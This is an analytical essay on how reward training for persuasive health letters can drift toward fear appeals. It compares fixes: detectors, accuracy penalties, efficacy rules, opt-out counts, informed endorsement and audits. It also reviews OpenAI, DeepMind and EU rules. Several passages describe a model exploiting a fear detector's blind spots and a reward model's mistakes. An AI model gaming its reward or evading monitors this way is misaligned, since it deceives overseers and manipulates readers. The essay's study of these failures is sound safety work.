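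The clinic wanted less fear, but it penalized the detector's mark, which the model could avoid without avoiding fear. Even an unlimited penalty would remove only the fear that the detector catches, and the total would still be 14%.

A better detector would help more. It would have to catch about 87% of fear appeals to keep the total from rising above 10%. If the developer trained harder, with β at 0.005, the detector would have to catch about 98%, and the original detector would leave fear in 55% of letters. Google DeepMind's judging model did well on clear examples of manipulation and poorly on harder ones, which suggests that such accuracy would be difficult to reach.

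The example assumes that hidden threats work as well as obvious ones. If hidden threats got only 21% compliance, total fear would fall to about 6%. They might be weaker because they are vaguer, or stronger because readers don't notice the pressure, as with the story about Margaret. The clinic could find out by having people read a random sample of letters, including ones the detector passed, and comparing the bookings from each kind.

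Detectors also flag ordinary letters by mistake. If this one flagged a tenth of them, the wrongly flagged letters would fall from 9% of the output to less than 0.1%. They would probably be the ones that mention cancer or death in plain terms, which some readers may need.

### Warnings that people need

Even a perfect detector could do harm if the clinic penalized every threat, because the easiest way to avoid the penalty is to leave out the danger. "Found late it often kills" might become "some bowel conditions are easier to treat early", and a reader could reasonably conclude that screening can wait. If fear appeals do bring in two more bookings per 100 letters, a clinic that dropped them from its letters to 100,000 people could lose 2,000 screenings.

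OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models' behavior, treats both needless alarm and failure to warn of danger as errors. In one example, a model watching live video sees someone walk away from a pan on a lit stove. An immediate warning is a violation because it is premature, but so is saying nothing once dark smoke rises from the pan. Penalizing every warning would teach a model to stay silent even after the smoke appears.

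*Appeal to fear in health care* proposes a test for when it is right to frighten people about their health. The facts must be true, and the amount of fear must fit them. Warnings about smoking pass because tobacco kills about half of long-term users. A warning that vaccines cause autism fails because it is false. Chiropractors' advertisements that frighten people about "subluxation", a supposed misalignment of the spine, also fail because no evidence supports the treatment they sell.

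The paper's closest parallel to bowel cancer is high blood pressure. It has no symptoms, so people learn they have it only by having their blood pressure measured, and only about half of the Americans who have it keep it under control. Campaigns call it "the silent killer", which is alarming, but a gentler phrase might leave people thinking they would notice if something were wrong.

Some critics object even to true warnings. In 2004, Hastings and colleagues pointed out that frightening advertisements against smoking may harm nonsmokers who see them. They also warned that people who doubt they can change may become more convinced that they can't escape the danger. Hackley and Kitchen argued that such advertising violates ethical and social justice norms. Others have defended it on the utilitarian ground that its benefits outweigh its harms. The evidence suggests that older people, whom researchers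 have particularly worried about frightening, are no more vulnerable than anyone else and may be more discerning.

Of every 100 people who receive the clinic's frightening letter, 20 would have booked anyway and 78 don't book, so the clinic frightens up to 100 people to gain two bookings. A utilitarian could accept that for a test that catches cancer early and reject it for a museum membership. But it also matters who is frightened. If the 78 are mostly people who can't get time off work or who dread hospitals, the letter frightens the people it helps least, which is close to what worried Hastings and colleagues.

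A model that writes a different letter to each person could reduce this harm by sending frightening warnings only to people likely to benefit. But it would have to predict who responds to fear, and it could use the same predictions to exploit anxious people. Targeting therefore makes it more important that the warnings are true.

### Paying only for accurate warnings

A reward can penalize misstated risks instead of fear. For each letter, a checker would compare the stated risk with the best available estimate for someone of the reader's age and history. The reward would fall if the letter overstated the danger or soothed the reader by understating it, but not if an accurate description was frightening.

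The shape of the penalty matters. Let d be the number of times a letter doubles the true risk, so that d is 1 for a letter that states twice the risk and −1 for one that states half. Suppose that each doubling raises compliance by two points. If the penalty is 0.05 × d², the model's net gain from exaggerating is:

net gain = 0.02d − 0.05d²

This is largest at d = 0.2, which means overstating the risk by about 15%. Squaring keeps the penalty for small errors close to zero, so a little exaggeration always increases the reward.

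A penalty of 0.05 for each doubling or halving of the risk, without the square, works better. Any exaggeration then loses more reward than it gains, so the accurate letter earns the highest reward. With β at 0.01, training would divide by about 20 the odds of a letter that doubled the risk.

The main difficulty is maintaining the estimates. Doctors have reasonable figures for the risk of cancer at different ages, but there is no agreed figure for how likely a candidate is to ruin the economy. On such subjects, the checker would have to either let predictions through unchecked or favour one side's view of the future.

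A letter can also mislead when every sentence in it is true. It might describe one real patient who died and leave out the many who recovered. "At your age you are at risk" contains no number to check, and "doubles your risk" can describe a rise from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000.

The clinic could catch misleading implications by asking a sample of readers how likely they now think they are to get bowel cancer, and penalizing the gap between their answers and the estimate. This would be slower than checking the text. It would also penalize the letter for false beliefs that readers already held, unless the clinic compared them with people who had received no letter.

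### Requiring a way to act

A developer could also withhold the reward from any threat without efficacy information. OpenAI's rules include an example of the distinction. A user with a loose grip on their knife asks on a video call whether they are chopping vegetables correctly. Telling them they are going to hurt themselves is a violation, which OpenAI labels "Warning without direction". The approved reply mentions the loose grip and recommends a video on handling knives.

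This rule would lose the clinic few bookings, because fear appeals have worked better on average with efficacy information than without it. For the same reason, it might change very little. Suppose half of the clinic's fear appeals explain how to act and get 24% compliance, while the other half don't and get 20%, the same as ordinary letters. Without the rule, training with β at 0.01 would raise the share of letters that use fear from 10% to about 75%, but only about 1% of letters would use fear without explaining how to act. Adding the rule would remove that 1% and leave the total share almost the same.

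The rule would matter most where alarm works without a remedy, for example if donors gave to a charity out of fear whether or not it explained what their money could achieve. It would lead models to offer a remedy alongside the fear, but would not reduce the amount of fear.

A model could satisfy the rule by putting a phone number at the bottom of a terrifying page, or by promising that screening will save the reader's life. The accuracy check should therefore cover the remedy as well as the danger. The reader may also be unable to take the suggested action. If every appointment is during working hours, "booking takes two minutes" won't help someone who can't take the morning off. A few true warnings have no good remedy, so a strict version of the rule would keep them from people who might want to know.

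### Counting what happens later

The clinic could wait several weeks and base the reward on attendance instead of a judgment of the text, with a deduction for each reader who opts out or complains. Distress would then lower the reward whenever it led a reader to do either.

The developer has to decide how heavily the reward should penalize an opt-out. At the rates in the earlier example of repeated messages, the frightening message loses its advantage once the penalty for an opt-out exceeds the reward for one completed act. That penalty is realistic for an organization that plans to keep writing, because a reader who opts out would otherwise have complied about once over the next five or six messages, assuming those were all plain. If an organization plans to write only once, an opt-out loses it no future compliance, and the developer would have to penalize opt-outs for the reader's sake.

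Complaints are harder to use because they are rare. If one reader in 1,000 complained about a plain letter and two in 1,000 about a frightening one, the clinic would need more than 23,000 readers for each letter to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It could pool complaints from many clinics, but patients in different places may complain about different things.

Delay also makes it harder to tell which message led someone to opt out. Someone who opts out in June may have been annoyed by the letter in April, the reminder in May or both. If the reward penalizes only the last message, the model learns to send frightening messages early and pleasant ones just before people opt out.

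Some harm never leads to a complaint or an opt-out. A reader who sleeps badly for a week and then gets the all-clear may feel grateful to the clinic, and a reader too frightened to open the next envelope may never opt out. A model might also learn to direct threats at people who rarely complain. Counting consequences such as complaints and opt-outs is still better than counting only bookings, particularly for repeated acts, where fear appeals seem to work least well anyway.

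### Asking people once they know more

A more ambitious reward would count a choice only if the person still endorsed it after learning what the letter had left out. Akbulut and colleagues define rational persuasion partly by whether the evidence withstands the person's own scrutiny, which this reward would give people a chance to apply. The clinic would tell patients their actual risk, the drawbacks of screening, and that a model had chosen the wording to get them to book, then ask whether they wanted to keep the appointment.

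The DeepMind study shows that informing people this thoroughly is practical, at least in an experiment. It ended with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory comprehension quiz for every participant. This debriefing was meant to undo any manipulation, but a developer could use a similar one and then ask people about the choice itself.

Suppose 22 of every 100 readers book after the frightening letter and four of them change their minds once they know more. After the plain letter, 20 book and one changes their mind. The rewards are 0.18 and 0.19, so the frightening letter goes from a two-point advantage to a one-point disadvantage. With β at 0.01, the frightening letter's share would fall from 10% to about 4% instead of rising to 45%.

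This reward still gives the model no credit when a reader understands the facts and decides against screening, so training still encourages the model to keep pushing. The clinic could instead reward any choice that people endorse, including a refusal. But then it would no longer be training the model to persuade, and it might get fewer bookings.

People also tend to defend what they have already done. Someone who has told their family about an appointment may endorse it to avoid the embarrassment of changing course. People who are still frightened by the letter may also not weigh the new facts calmly. Asking them before the test result arrives would at least keep the result from influencing their answer. The explanation could also introduce bias, so someone other than the developer should write it.

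Most patients won't watch a video and take a quiz about a letter. A developer could ask a random sample to do both and train a reward model on their answers to predict everyone else's, but the language model could then exploit the reward model's mistakes, as it exploited the fear detector's.

### Auditing the trained model

All of these rewards can fail in ways the developer did not foresee, so it makes sense to also measure drift by having raters compare the trained model's letters with the original model's. If fear appeals have increased and the extra warnings are unjustified, the developer could go back to an earlier version or train again with a stronger KL penalty.

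In the detector example, raters would need to read about 850 letters from each model to have an 80% chance of noticing the rise from 10% to 14%. Paying them costs more than running a detector, but much less than the training data. The raters' judgements aren't part of the reward, so the model can't learn to avoid them during training.

The developer can accidentally undo this protection by adjusting and retesting a model that fails the audit until it passes. Suppose the audit has an 80% chance of catching the drift. Among ten models that had all drifted by the same amount, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A developer who released the first model to pass would be releasing one that passed by chance. A final check with new requests and new raters would reduce this risk, provided the developer ran it only once.

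### What company rules and EU law cover

Rules about manipulation can govern the method, the harm or both. Akbulut and colleagues, who also make this distinction, argue that manipulation always does some harm as a process, because it undermines people's ability to decide for themselves, while harm from the outcome depends on whether the manipulation succeeds and leaves the person worse off. They also found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how well it persuaded people, so a rule that covers only the method can miss the harm, and vice versa.

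OpenAI's rules mostly govern the method of persuasion. Under the October 2025 version, a model must not write content designed to manipulate the political views of a particular person or demographic group, and neither developers nor users can override this. Forbidden requests include one for an advertisement that "plays on the fears of American Gen Z" about the Chinese Communist Party and one for posts that stir up young British adults against the government by emphasizing their economic anxieties. The rule applies to both without proof that they would cause harm. A model may still write persuasive political content for a broad audience.

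This rule would not apply to the clinic's letter, which is written for people of a certain age but is not political. OpenAI also forbids models from steering users toward the model's own agenda, including by psychological manipulation or selective emphasis. But a model trained to fill appointments would be pursuing the clinic's agenda, and OpenAI permits most persuasion on request.

The honesty rule is probably the most relevant to drift. It covers both false statements and withholding facts that would materially change someone's understanding. By default, it would count against a letter that stated double the actual risk and one that hid the risk. Developers can override this default with explicit instructions, though OpenAI's separate usage policies forbid some kinds of deception.

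OpenAI has since revised the document. The *Model Release Notes* summarize updates from December 2025 and August 2026, which dealt largely with teenagers, and mention no change to the rules on manipulation.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) focuses on whether a model is capable of causing large-scale harm. It lists harmful manipulation, alongside cyberattacks and weapons, among the ways people could misuse a model. The company tests for dangerous capabilities before it first releases a new frontier model. If a model reaches the critical level for a dangerous capability, the company will release it only after judging that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. In making that judgement, it can consider whether other public models are already as capable.

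Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a critical level for manipulation, describing it as the power to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. Google DeepMind (2026) still calls the level exploratory. The framework also has a lower level for weapons, at which some precautions begin, but no such level for manipulation.

Drift toward fear appeals could easily stay below this threshold. In the first worked example, the share of frightening letters rose from 10% to 45%, but bookings rose by less than one percentage point, so the model became barely more persuasive. The clinic also had no intention of misusing the model.

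Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits certain manipulative practices, including subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, the ban applies only when the practice causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It would therefore be hard to apply to a true warning that leads someone to get a useful test, but could apply much more easily to a false warning that frightens a sick person out of effective treatment, if the method was also one the Act prohibits.

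A letter that makes each reader lose a night's sleep would probably not count as significant harm, even if a million people received it. Akbulut and colleagues note in general terms that small harms to individuals could add up to a large harm to society. This is one reason they include harm that falls short of "significant" in their own definition of a harmful outcome.

Writing a rule does not ensure that a model follows it. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six companies against their developers' published rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on Anthropic's constitution for its models, the highest result. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules but did worse on avoiding political manipulation. Both models are now old, and OpenAI has since published its own tests of how well its models follow its rules (Guo and Wolfe, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, 2026). A developer who trains one of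 these models further for persuasion would have to run such tests again, because an earlier score is weak evidence of how the model behaves after training on a new reward.
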